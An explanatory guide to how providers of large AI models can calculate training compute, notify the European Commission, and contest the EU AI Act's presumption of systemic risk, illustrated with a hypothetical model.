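# Rebutting the EU presumption of systemic risk for AI models trained above 10^25 FLOP

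## The presumption of systemic risk and the right to contest it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models on which companies build those products. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce that chapter, which it does through its AI Office.

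Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under Chapter V. Providers of the most capable models have more, because the legislator considered that such models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is among the most capable. The provider can contest this, but it must do so when it notifies the Commission of the model and must convince the Commission that the model is an exception.

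### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different downstream systems or applications, however the provider releases it. Large language models are the typical example. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system that people can use as a product.

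That definition contains no number, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model can meet these criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them. One of the Commission's examples is a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which meets the criteria but is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

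This matters at the top of the scale too, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models. A provider who spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that plays chess and does nothing else would have no presumption to rebut. (The provider of a large language model can't take that way out.)

### Why the law counts arithmetic

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a measure of speed. A processor that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand such processors, working in parallel with no losses, would take under twelve days.

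The AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. According to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules, systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, and training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force. The legislator therefore set an "initial threshold", which the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). The legislator also acknowledged that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, when people start to use it.

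That concession helps to explain the choice. A benchmark score requires a model to test, but a provider has to plan and reserve its compute before training starts, so it can know early that it will cross the threshold. The Commission gives a further reason in paragraph 16 of the guidelines, where it defends the lower 10^23 figure. It says compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it also calls compute "an imperfect proxy".

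A rebuttal can succeed because training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities. Two teams can use the same amount and produce models of quite different quality. The most advanced models also keep improving while the threshold stays fixed. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might be among the best in the world one year and well behind a few years later, but the presumption would still apply to it.

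The Commission can change the threshold, and Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As of December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this part. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, publishes the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026 and flags the passages that the Omnibus changed. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages have no such flag.

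### The chain of rules, step by step

Model X is a hypothetical language model that its provider, a company outside the EU, plans to train with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and release under an open-source licence.

Article 51(1) sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as one "with systemic risk". Under point (a), the model must have high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the Commission designates the model by its own decision. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed" those on record for the most advanced general-purpose models. The test is therefore a comparison with other models, but the definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, which tests to use, or how close a match has to be.

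Point (a) would be hard to apply on its own, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The invented Model X, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore presumed to have them for now. Nobody has to test the model, and the Commission doesn't have to take a decision. It interprets the law to mean that a model is in the systemic-risk class from the moment it meets the condition (paragraph 27 of the guidelines).

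Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, not that it poses systemic risk. Article 3(65) connects the two by defining systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to propagate at scale across the value chain, meaning through the many companies and products that build on the model. Recital 111 merges the two steps by referring to a presumption that the model is one with systemic risks. It is better for a provider to address capabilities and risk separately, because they are different points to contest.

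Article 52 sets out the procedure. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. If the provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model, it can designate it as a model with systemic risk.

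Then comes the right to contest, which takes up a single sentence in Article 52(2). Several of its phrases do a lot of work:

- The provider may present its arguments "with its notification". The Act has no separate, later stage for a rebuttal, so the two-week clock runs for the arguments as well.
- The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated". The Act doesn't define this, but a bare assertion that the model is unremarkable clearly won't do.
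- They must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. The legislator expected most models above the line to stay in the class.
- The reason must lie in the model's "specific characteristics". On a natural reading that rules out a general complaint that 10^25 is too low, however good the complaint is.

The rebuttal provision covers a model that presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement in Article 51(1)(a) that the model have high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this oddly requires a provider to concede the capabilities and dispute only the risk, even if its whole argument is that the model isn't very capable. The Commission reads the provision more generously and lets a provider argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it presents no systemic risks despite having them. It reasons from the definition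 of systemic risk that if such risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, a model without those capabilities can't present them.

Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the provider's arguments if it concludes that they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not been able to demonstrate the absence of systemic risks. The model then counts as one with systemic risk. The burden is therefore on the provider, and doubt counts against it. No matching paragraph covers accepted arguments, and the consequences of acceptance follow from the guidelines instead.

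### What the provider stands to gain

A model remains subject to Chapter V after a successful rebuttal. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply whether the model was trained above or below 10^25 FLOP.

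What it can escape is the layer on top. The artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page has the full list of extra duties for models with systemic risk:

- Model evaluation, with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm or misbehave, and the provider has to document it.
- Assessment and mitigation of possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
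- Tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
- An adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and for its physical infrastructure.

In paragraph 24 of the guidelines, the Commission holds that providers must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which it counts from the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities. A provider can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Otherwise, it has to demonstrate another adequate means of complying.

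For open-source developers the stakes are higher, because they have something to lose as well. Under Article 53(2) a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, owes neither the documentation for the authorities nor the documentation for downstream companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider from outside the EU need not appoint a representative in the EU, and that the licence must come without monetisation. None of this holds for a model with systemic risk. So if the classification of the invented Model X stands, its provider has to write both sets of documentation, appoint a representative, and carry out everything in Article 55. (What cybersecurity should mean for weights that anyone can download is a fair question. Article 55 has no separate rule for open models.)

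### When the duties apply

*Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a European Commission web page that accompanies the guidelines themselves, gives the dates for these duties. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

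The gap between the earlier two dates was deliberate. Chapter V and Chapter XII, the Act's chapter on penalties, began to apply in August 2025, but Article 113 (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*) made an exception for Article 101, the provision in Chapter XII on fines for providers of general-purpose models. For a year, a provider could therefore breach its duties without risking a fine. During that year the AI Office also treated companies that had signed the code of practice but not yet carried out all of it as acting in good faith. Both forms of leniency have ended, so a provider that notifies a new model today does so under the full regime. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but it didn't change the dates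 for general-purpose models.

### The guidelines and their two versions

Article 52(2) is one sentence long, so most of the detail about rebuttals comes from the Commission's guidelines. In paragraph 9, the Commission acknowledges that these do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it also says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider can argue that the guidelines misread the Act, but the Commission both wrote them and rules on rebuttals. The provider would have to go to court to get a ruling from another body.

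The Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines on 18 July 2025, under the number C(2025) 5045. Formal adoption had to wait for translations into all the EU languages (*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) and followed in November 2025, under the number C(2025) 7719.

All paragraph numbers here and below are those of the July text, C(2025) 5045, which appears to number two lines by mistake. Number 21 is on a line within an example about a music generator, and 42 is on what should be the second of two bullet points about the effects of a decision. Paragraph 28 also refers to "paragraph 28" for a matter covered in paragraph 29, which suggests that the stray 21 raised every later number by one. If both errors were corrected, the numbers would be one lower from paragraph 22 on and two lower after 42. A provider who relies on paragraph 34, for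 example, should therefore quote its words as well as its number, and check both against C(2025) 7719 before filing.

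## Counting the compute and filing on time

A provider that wants to contest the classification first needs to know the model's cumulative training compute and the notification deadline. The presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission treats how far a model exceeds that threshold as evidence of how capable it is. The provider's arguments are due with the notification, often before training has started. A provider that starts collecting evidence only once the two-week notification period has begun will probably file a weak case.

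### What counts towards 10^25

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses in the annex to its guidelines (paragraph 118). For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it means cumulative compute, which is broader. So a provider can't simply reuse the figure it worked out for the 10^23 rule of thumb.

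The broader sense comes from Recital 111, which covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on much less data). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) relied on this recital to conclude that fine-tuning probably counts in the EU, whereas the US Executive Order 14110 had left that unclear. The Commission has since adopted a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples, and warns that the list of exclusions may change:

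| Compute spent on | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, in pre-training or fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Model evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | No |
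| Research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, including failed experiments | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can add a lot to the total. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models further on private document collections, describes a process of this kind. Several openly available models answer the same question, another model compares the answers in pairs, and the developers keep the highest-ranked answer and one worse answer for contrast. If such data stays private, the provider has to count the compute for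 every answer. The Commission doesn't mention the compute for running the judging model, but it seems to count under the general rule.

The same project shows how hard it can be to decide which research compute counts. Its developers chose the mix of training data by training and testing models, some of them small stand-ins, on different mixes, while a statistical model used the results to pick the next mix to try. The Commission excludes from the count experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans". Because software also used the results here, a provider that runs a similar search should either count its compute or explain why it hasn't.

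Distillation is the biggest exclusion. The European Commission's FAQ for the AI Act Service Desk says that a provider must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the parent model. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model that it keeps to itself, distil it into a model that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and stay below the threshold with the smaller model, though the Commission could still designate that model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting teacher models and cites a 2025 Commission document in support, so the Commission seems to have changed its mind before it issued the guidelines. The paper would also exclude the compute behind existing open resources, whereas the Commission counts the compute behind existing weights, even open ones.

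### Two ways to estimate it

Providers may use any estimation method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report (paragraph 123). They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission describes two approaches, one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware.

The invented Model X can serve as the example for both. It is a dense language model, meaning that it uses all of its 250 billion parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). Its provider first planned to use the 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP mentioned earlier, but has since decided to train it on more text. The final plan is 15.2 trillion training tokens, including those for fine-tuning.

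For large dense models of this type, the architecture-based approach comes down to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way such models learn. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), and in about twice as many operations when the training software works out how to correct the parameter (the backward pass). For Model X:

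6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (1.52 × 10^13) = 2.28 × 10^25 FLOP

If the provider also generated a trillion tokens of private synthetic data with a model of the same size, that compute would count too. Generating text needs only forward passes, so the factor is 2 instead of 6, and the addition is 2 × (2.5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total becomes 2.33 × 10^25 FLOP, which still rounds to 2.3 × 10^25.

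For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P in the formula should be the number of active parameters. The formula also ignores the part of the compute that grows with the length of the input. The Commission considers that part negligible for large models, but a provider that trains on very long documents should check whether this holds for its model.

The hardware-based approach starts from the machines instead:

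C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U their average utilisation, the share of that peak they actually reach. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Model X's provider plans to use 8,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

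8,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based figure is about 9% above the architecture-based one, well inside the 30% margin. Some difference is normal because the chips may also redo work after a crash or recompute intermediate results, which the provider needn't count. The provider can report 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and mention the hardware-based figure as a cross-check.

Utilisation is the easiest part of a hardware estimate to get wrong. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be 95% while the chip performs arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate. Using 95% in the formula would put Model X at 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider would greatly overstate to the Commission how far the model exceeds the threshold.

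Utilisation also differs between stages of training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model whose developers assessed it under the AI Act, used a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second for each chip and measured the utilisation of each phase. Post-training, the fine-tuning and alignment work that follows pre-training, took about 4,000 chip-hours and 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 8% utilisation. The 50% that the Commission assumes in its worked examples would have given a FLOP count about six times as high.

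*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, like the other jurisdictions it examines, relies on compute figures that developers report themselves and has no independent technical way to verify them. A provider that wants the Commission to believe the rest of its case therefore has reason to keep logs and show its calculation.

### When the estimate straddles the threshold

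With a 30% margin either way, any estimate between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could fall on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold. Model X is above that range, because 30% less than 2.3 × 10^25 is still 1.6 × 10^25. If its provider had planned for only 7 trillion tokens, though, the architecture formula would give 1.05 × 10^25, and a hardware estimate might give 0.93 × 10^25.

The guidelines have no special rule for estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold. Under paragraph 31, a provider whose estimate meets the threshold should notify, and one whose estimate falls short should monitor its compute closely. A provider may also have to notify if it can reasonably foresee that it is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, so choosing the lower of two estimates is not safe. A sensible provider would first try to narrow the gap by measuring utilisation on a short test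 run and adding up the smaller items, such as synthetic data. If the best estimate is still close to the threshold, it can either cap the training run well below 10^25 or notify and include its rebuttal arguments. Notifying takes some paperwork, but a provider that stays silent and turns out to be over the threshold is exposed to designation and a fine.

Disputing the count is different from disputing the presumption. A provider that counts 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP is arguing that Article 51(2) doesn't apply to its model, so it doesn't need to show that the model is exceptional and has nothing to file under Article 52(2). According to the Service Desk FAQ, the Commission does not expect a notification from providers below the threshold unless it has designated their model. A provider above the threshold has to accept the count and argue that its model is exceptional. The presumption applies to Model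 X whether its total is 2.3 or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The two-week clock

The two-week notification period can start as soon as a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the period has started. The law firm Quinn Emanuel likewise reads the guidelines as requiring notification before training if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model will qualify.

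Suppose Model X's provider approves its compute plan on 1 March and starts the 90-day run on 1 April. The notification is due by 15 March at the latest, but there won't be a finished model to test until the end of June, so the arguments in the notification have to rely on forecasts. It is also doubtful whether the two-week period began on 1 March. The first budget of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP already exceeded the threshold, so if the provider committed to it in January, the deadline passed before the revised plan existed. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify whether the period begins with approval of a budget, a contract for chips or some other event. A provider should pick the earliest plausible event and write down its reasons.

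A provider could argue that it need not notify the Commission until release, because under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release or use. In an analysis of how the Act treats models that companies use internally, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research takes this exemption to cover pre-training and post-training. But Article 52(1) expressly covers models that have yet to meet the threshold, and Recital 112 refers to providers knowing "before the training is completed". Requiring notification before release fits the wording of the procedure better, and the Commission will enforce that reading.

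A provider whose model starts below the threshold still has to keep counting its compute. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells them under new names. If a pre-training run took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and two later rounds of training take 10^24 each, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25. Recital 111 refers to compute spent before deployment, which might exclude rounds after release. But in paragraph 31 the Commission asks providers to monitor compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", so it is safer to include those rounds.

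The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, concludes that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

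### What to file, and where

Under paragraph 32, the notification should cover in particular:

- the provider's estimate of the compute that triggered the duty to notify, in FLOP and to two significant figures;
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

Rounding to two significant figures can mislead near the threshold. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which looks exactly at the threshold, so the provider should also give the unrounded figure.

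A provider arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities should add what it knows at that point about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also "strongly" advises including anything else that bears on capability (paragraph 35), such as the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, data curation, training techniques, input and output types, and the expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can take in at once).

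For Model X, the compute part could fit on a page. It would include the figure of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the 6 × P × D calculation with the synthetic data added, the hardware cross-check of 2.5 × 10^25, and an explanation of where the 40% utilisation came from. The arguments that follow it take most of the work.

The European Commission requires the provider, or its authorised representative in the EU, to file through the EU SEND platform. In 2025 the Commission told providers to contact an AI Office mailbox instead, and copies of that instruction are still online. The Commission's web page on the guidelines links to technical instructions and an explanatory notice for the template.

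### Adding arguments later

The Act does not provide for further arguments after the notification, but the Commission says in its Service Desk FAQ that it "may take into account new information" that a provider submits later, once that information becomes available. It links this to the provider's right to good administration. Its decision may also allow for uncertainties in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment.

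This helps a provider that notifies before training and gets its first real benchmark results months later. But "may" leaves the decision to the Commission, and the FAQ refers to new information, which might not include new arguments. It is unclear whether a provider that notified without any arguments could present its first ones later, and there is no deadline for supplements. The formal right to request reassessment in Article 52(5) doesn't solve this, because it applies only to models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4).

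The safest course is to file a complete argument with the notification, even if some of the evidence is provisional, and to list which results will follow and when. Later test scores then support an argument the Commission already has.

### Providers who modify someone else's model

A company can also have to notify because it has modified another company's model. The Commission regards a modifier as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. (This is paragraph 63 in the July text, but the guidelines' own cross-references call it paragraph 60, because a third stray number, at 59, pushes up the later ones.)

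If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then notify under Article 52(1), with the same information about compute, and comply with the duties for models with systemic risk. For Model X, the threshold of a third of the original compute is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 5 trillion tokens of further training. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a third of 10^25 instead, which is a stricter test at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.2 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach these levels.

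A modifier in this position can also contest the classification. Paragraph 34 lets a provider argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities whenever a presumption triggered the notification, and mentions the compute threshold only as an example. Unlike Model X's original provider, the modifier can also object that the presumption based on modification appears only in the guidelines, which are not binding. The presumption in Article 51(2) is based on compute.

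That objection may not help the company much, because of the rule on existing weights. If the compute used to train a provider's starting weights counts toward the new model's total, a company that adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP to Model X has a model with a total of about 3.1 × 10^25, which falls under Article 51(2) directly. The same reasoning would apply to a company that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, although the original model never had systemic risk. The Commission doesn't explain how the rule on existing weights and the one-third test fit together. A modifier that passes the one-third mark should add its own compute to the original model's and notify the Commission if the sum exceeds 10^25.

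## Choosing the ground on which to contest

A provider that accepts its compute count can argue on two grounds that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The capability ground is that the model is less capable than the presumption assumes. The risk ground is that the model presents no systemic risk even though it is among the most capable. The European Commission recognises both in its general FAQ, where the risk ground covers models that present no systemic risks "for other reasons".

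The capability ground requires a comparison with other models, mostly through test scores, and a provider can succeed on it without discussing bioweapons or elections. The risk ground requires proof that the model poses none of the kinds of systemic risk the Act covers, even though the provider admits that the model is one of the best in the world. Most providers, including the provider of the hypothetical Model X, will do better with the capability ground.

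### What Article 52(2) lets a provider argue

The wording of Article 52(2) fits the risk ground better. Read literally, "although it meets that requirement" means the provider concedes that its model has high-impact capabilities, and "exceptionally" suggests a model that is among the most advanced but lacks the danger such models normally pose.

"That requirement" could also mean the compute threshold, which would suit the capability ground because the provider would concede only its FLOP count. Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives this reading some support. It refers to "requirements that lead to the presumption" and describes the right to contest without any "although". However, Article 52(2) opens with a model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is to have the capabilities, and training compute appears only in Article 51(2).

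The European Commission relies on the definition of systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, rather than on either reading (paragraph 34 of the guidelines). On that view, a model without those capabilities can't present systemic risk even if it does harm. A mediocre chatbot might spread prejudice to millions of users, and its provider could still win on the capability ground, though the Commission could then designate the model because of its reach.

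A simpler argument rests on the wording of Article 51(2), which "presumes" that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. If no provider could ever show that its model lacked them, the presumption would be a fixed rule, and the legislator could have written it as one.

The Commission's guidance is mostly about the capability ground, including when it is appropriate, what evidence to file and how the Commission will assess that evidence (paragraphs 34, 35 and 37 to 39). Only paragraph 40 covers the risk ground, and it rules out one argument without giving an example of one that would work. The Commission accepts in paragraph 33 that models with high-impact capabilities only "typically" present systemic risks, so the risk ground exists. But a provider that relies on it has to work out for itself what to prove.

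Whichever ground it chooses, a provider has to connect its case to the model's "specific characteristics". On the capability ground, that means explaining why the model is weaker than expected for its training compute. Model X's provider might show that it trained on lightly filtered web text, or that it did very little fine-tuning for reasoning. Paragraph 35 lists technical details, such as data curation and training techniques, that could provide such an explanation. Without one, low scores leave the Commission unsure whether the model is weak or was tested badly.

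### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

The risk ground works only if a model with high-impact capabilities can still fall outside the systemic-risk class. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that it can, because such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the classification.

They acknowledge that Article 51(1) seems to support the opposite view, because high-impact capabilities are enough to meet one of its two conditions. Read alone, it would cover all of the most advanced models, including one that for some reason can't cause systemic harm. They instead read it together with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). High-impact capabilities don't guarantee the significant impact or the spread across the value chain that the definition requires, so on their reading a model must also exhibit systemic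 risk to belong in the class.

The most direct objection comes from Recital 111, under which a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Recitals don't bind as articles do, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one is hard to reconcile with "not sufficient". The Commission takes the same view as the recital. It says in paragraph 38 that high-impact capabilities "determine whether" a model is in the class, and in paragraph 27 it applies the duties from the moment a model has them. A study of how to identify high-impact capabilities makes the same assumption. It appears in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

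The reading that best fits all of these provisions is that high-impact capabilities put a model in the systemic-risk class by default, and the provider can remove it under Article 52(2) by proving that the risk is absent. If capabilities alone decided classification, Article 52(2) would make little sense as literally worded, because it allows a model that meets the capability condition to avoid classification.

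This default reading and that of Hacker and colleagues have nearly the same result for a provider that notifies on time, because the provider bears the burden of proof under both. The difference could matter to a provider that never notified and now faces a fine. If systemic risk is part of the test for the class, that provider could argue that its model never belonged to the class. Article 52(1) would still be a problem for that provider, because it ties the duty to notify to the capabilities alone.

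### Why safety measures don't help

Hacker and colleagues give a model with "near-perfect guardrails" as an example of a capable model without systemic risk. A provider can't use that example before the Commission, because under paragraph 40 existing or planned mitigations are not suitable grounds for leaving the class. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can count the same measures towards its duty to mitigate risks under Article 55(1).

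There is good reason not to count safeguards when a provider contests the presumption. If a provider escaped the class because its filters worked well at the time of filing, it would have no duty under Article 55 to keep them working, test them against new attacks or report serious incidents when they failed.

The exclusion of mitigations is still open to challenge. Article 52(2) refers to the model's specific characteristics and doesn't mention mitigations. A provider could argue that refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, changes the model's weights and is as much a characteristic as its size. The argument is respectable, but the Commission has already rejected it, so a provider would have to persuade a court. The law firm DLA Piper also reads the guidelines as not allowing mitigations to rebut the presumption.

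Some measures are harder to place. Imagine four things that the provider of a very capable model might do about biological weapons:

- It trains the model to refuse questions about them.
- It runs a filter that blocks dangerous answers.
- It sells access only to companies that it has vetted.
- It leaves papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data.

One way to sort these measures is to ask whether the risk would return if someone removed them. It would return if someone undid refusal training with further fine-tuning, switched off the filter, or stole the weights of the restricted model, because the dangerous ability is still in the model. But when the data is left out of training, the model never learns the material, and someone would have to train it further to supply what is missing.

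The guidelines don't contain this test, but they lend it some support. Paragraph 35 lists data curation among the information that may bear on a model's capabilities. In an April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, the AI Office wrote that the "specific characteristics of the training data" could offer grounds for rebuttal. That passage concerned a different presumption, about whether a model is general-purpose, and the draft has no legal force. Still, the AI Office used almost the words of Article 52(2) to describe a feature of the data.

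The Commission could answer that a provider who leaves out data for safety reasons is taking a safety measure, and that paragraph 40 makes no exception for measures taken before training. Leaving a paper out of the training data also doesn't stop a model from reading it when a user pastes it in or the model finds it with a search tool, which is one reason why expected tool use and context length matter. And leaving out pathogen research addresses only one danger, since a model trained without it may still be very good at breaking into computers. Hacker and colleagues note that the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

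Unlearning techniques, which try to make a trained model forget what it has learned, fall somewhere between removing an ability and mitigating it. If a short round of fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, unlearning only suppressed it, and the Commission would have good reason to treat the technique as a mitigation. A provider that wants to rely on unlearning or on data left out of training should test the model after deliberate attempts to restore the ability, and present the results as evidence of what the model can't do.

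*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes AI Luminate, a benchmark that measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. A model can score well on it by refusing, which is evidence of a mitigation. Tests of what a model knows or can do, such as its skill at offensive hacking, are better evidence for the risk ground, provided that the model isn't refusing or holding back.

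### What is left of the risk ground

Without mitigations, a provider has to find something about the model or its market that removes the risk. This could be small reach, a narrow modality (the kind of input and output a model handles) or little added risk compared with weaker models.

Showing that a model has few users addresses only part of the definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the EU market. Although the Act often refers to reach, that impact can come from reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, security and the other interests the definition protects. A model that is among the world's best could therefore meet the definition even if only 300 research institutes in the EU used it.

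Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, explain why this gap matters. They associate reach with harms that build up through ordinary use, such as a political or cultural bias that gradually shifts the views of millions of people. These harms don't require a very capable model. The dangers of frontier capabilities are more closely tied to deliberate misuse, such as using a model to prepare a cyberattack. Just one of those 300 institutes, or one person with a stolen password, might be enough for such misuse.

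Reach is also difficult to prove. Röttger and colleagues would count the users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a set period, such as a month. That works for a provider that runs its own chatbot, but less well for access through a programming interface, where one customer may be a company that serves thousands of people. Röttger and colleagues reject public figures such as download counts, which don't show how many people use a model. Model X's provider plans to release it openly, so other companies may host it, and only they would know how many people use their services.

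A narrow modality is a more useful ground for rebuttal. A model confined to one narrow task isn't general-purpose and has no presumption to rebut, so the relevant cases are general-purpose models that don't produce language. According to paragraph 19 of the guidelines, models that generate images or video typically have a narrower range of capabilities than language models, though they may still be general-purpose.

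Take an invented video model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and better than any rival at making video from text. Its provider might try the capability ground and point out that the model can't write code or solve a physics problem. But Annex XIII, the Act's list of criteria for designating models, refers to "state of the art thresholds" for each modality. If the Commission compares the model with other video models, it is the most advanced of them. The risk ground then looks better, since a model that only makes video can't plan a cyberattack. Harmful manipulation remains a problem, because convincing fake footage could mislead voters. (A narrow modality can also make things worse. The example that Annex XIII gives of a specific type of input and output is biological sequences.)

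The provider could respond that older video models already make convincing fakes. Here a second argument by Hacker and colleagues helps. They set out three ways to read the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities:

- The *category* of risk, such as support for cyberattacks, must be new to the most advanced models. This would exclude many risks, since older models pose them too.
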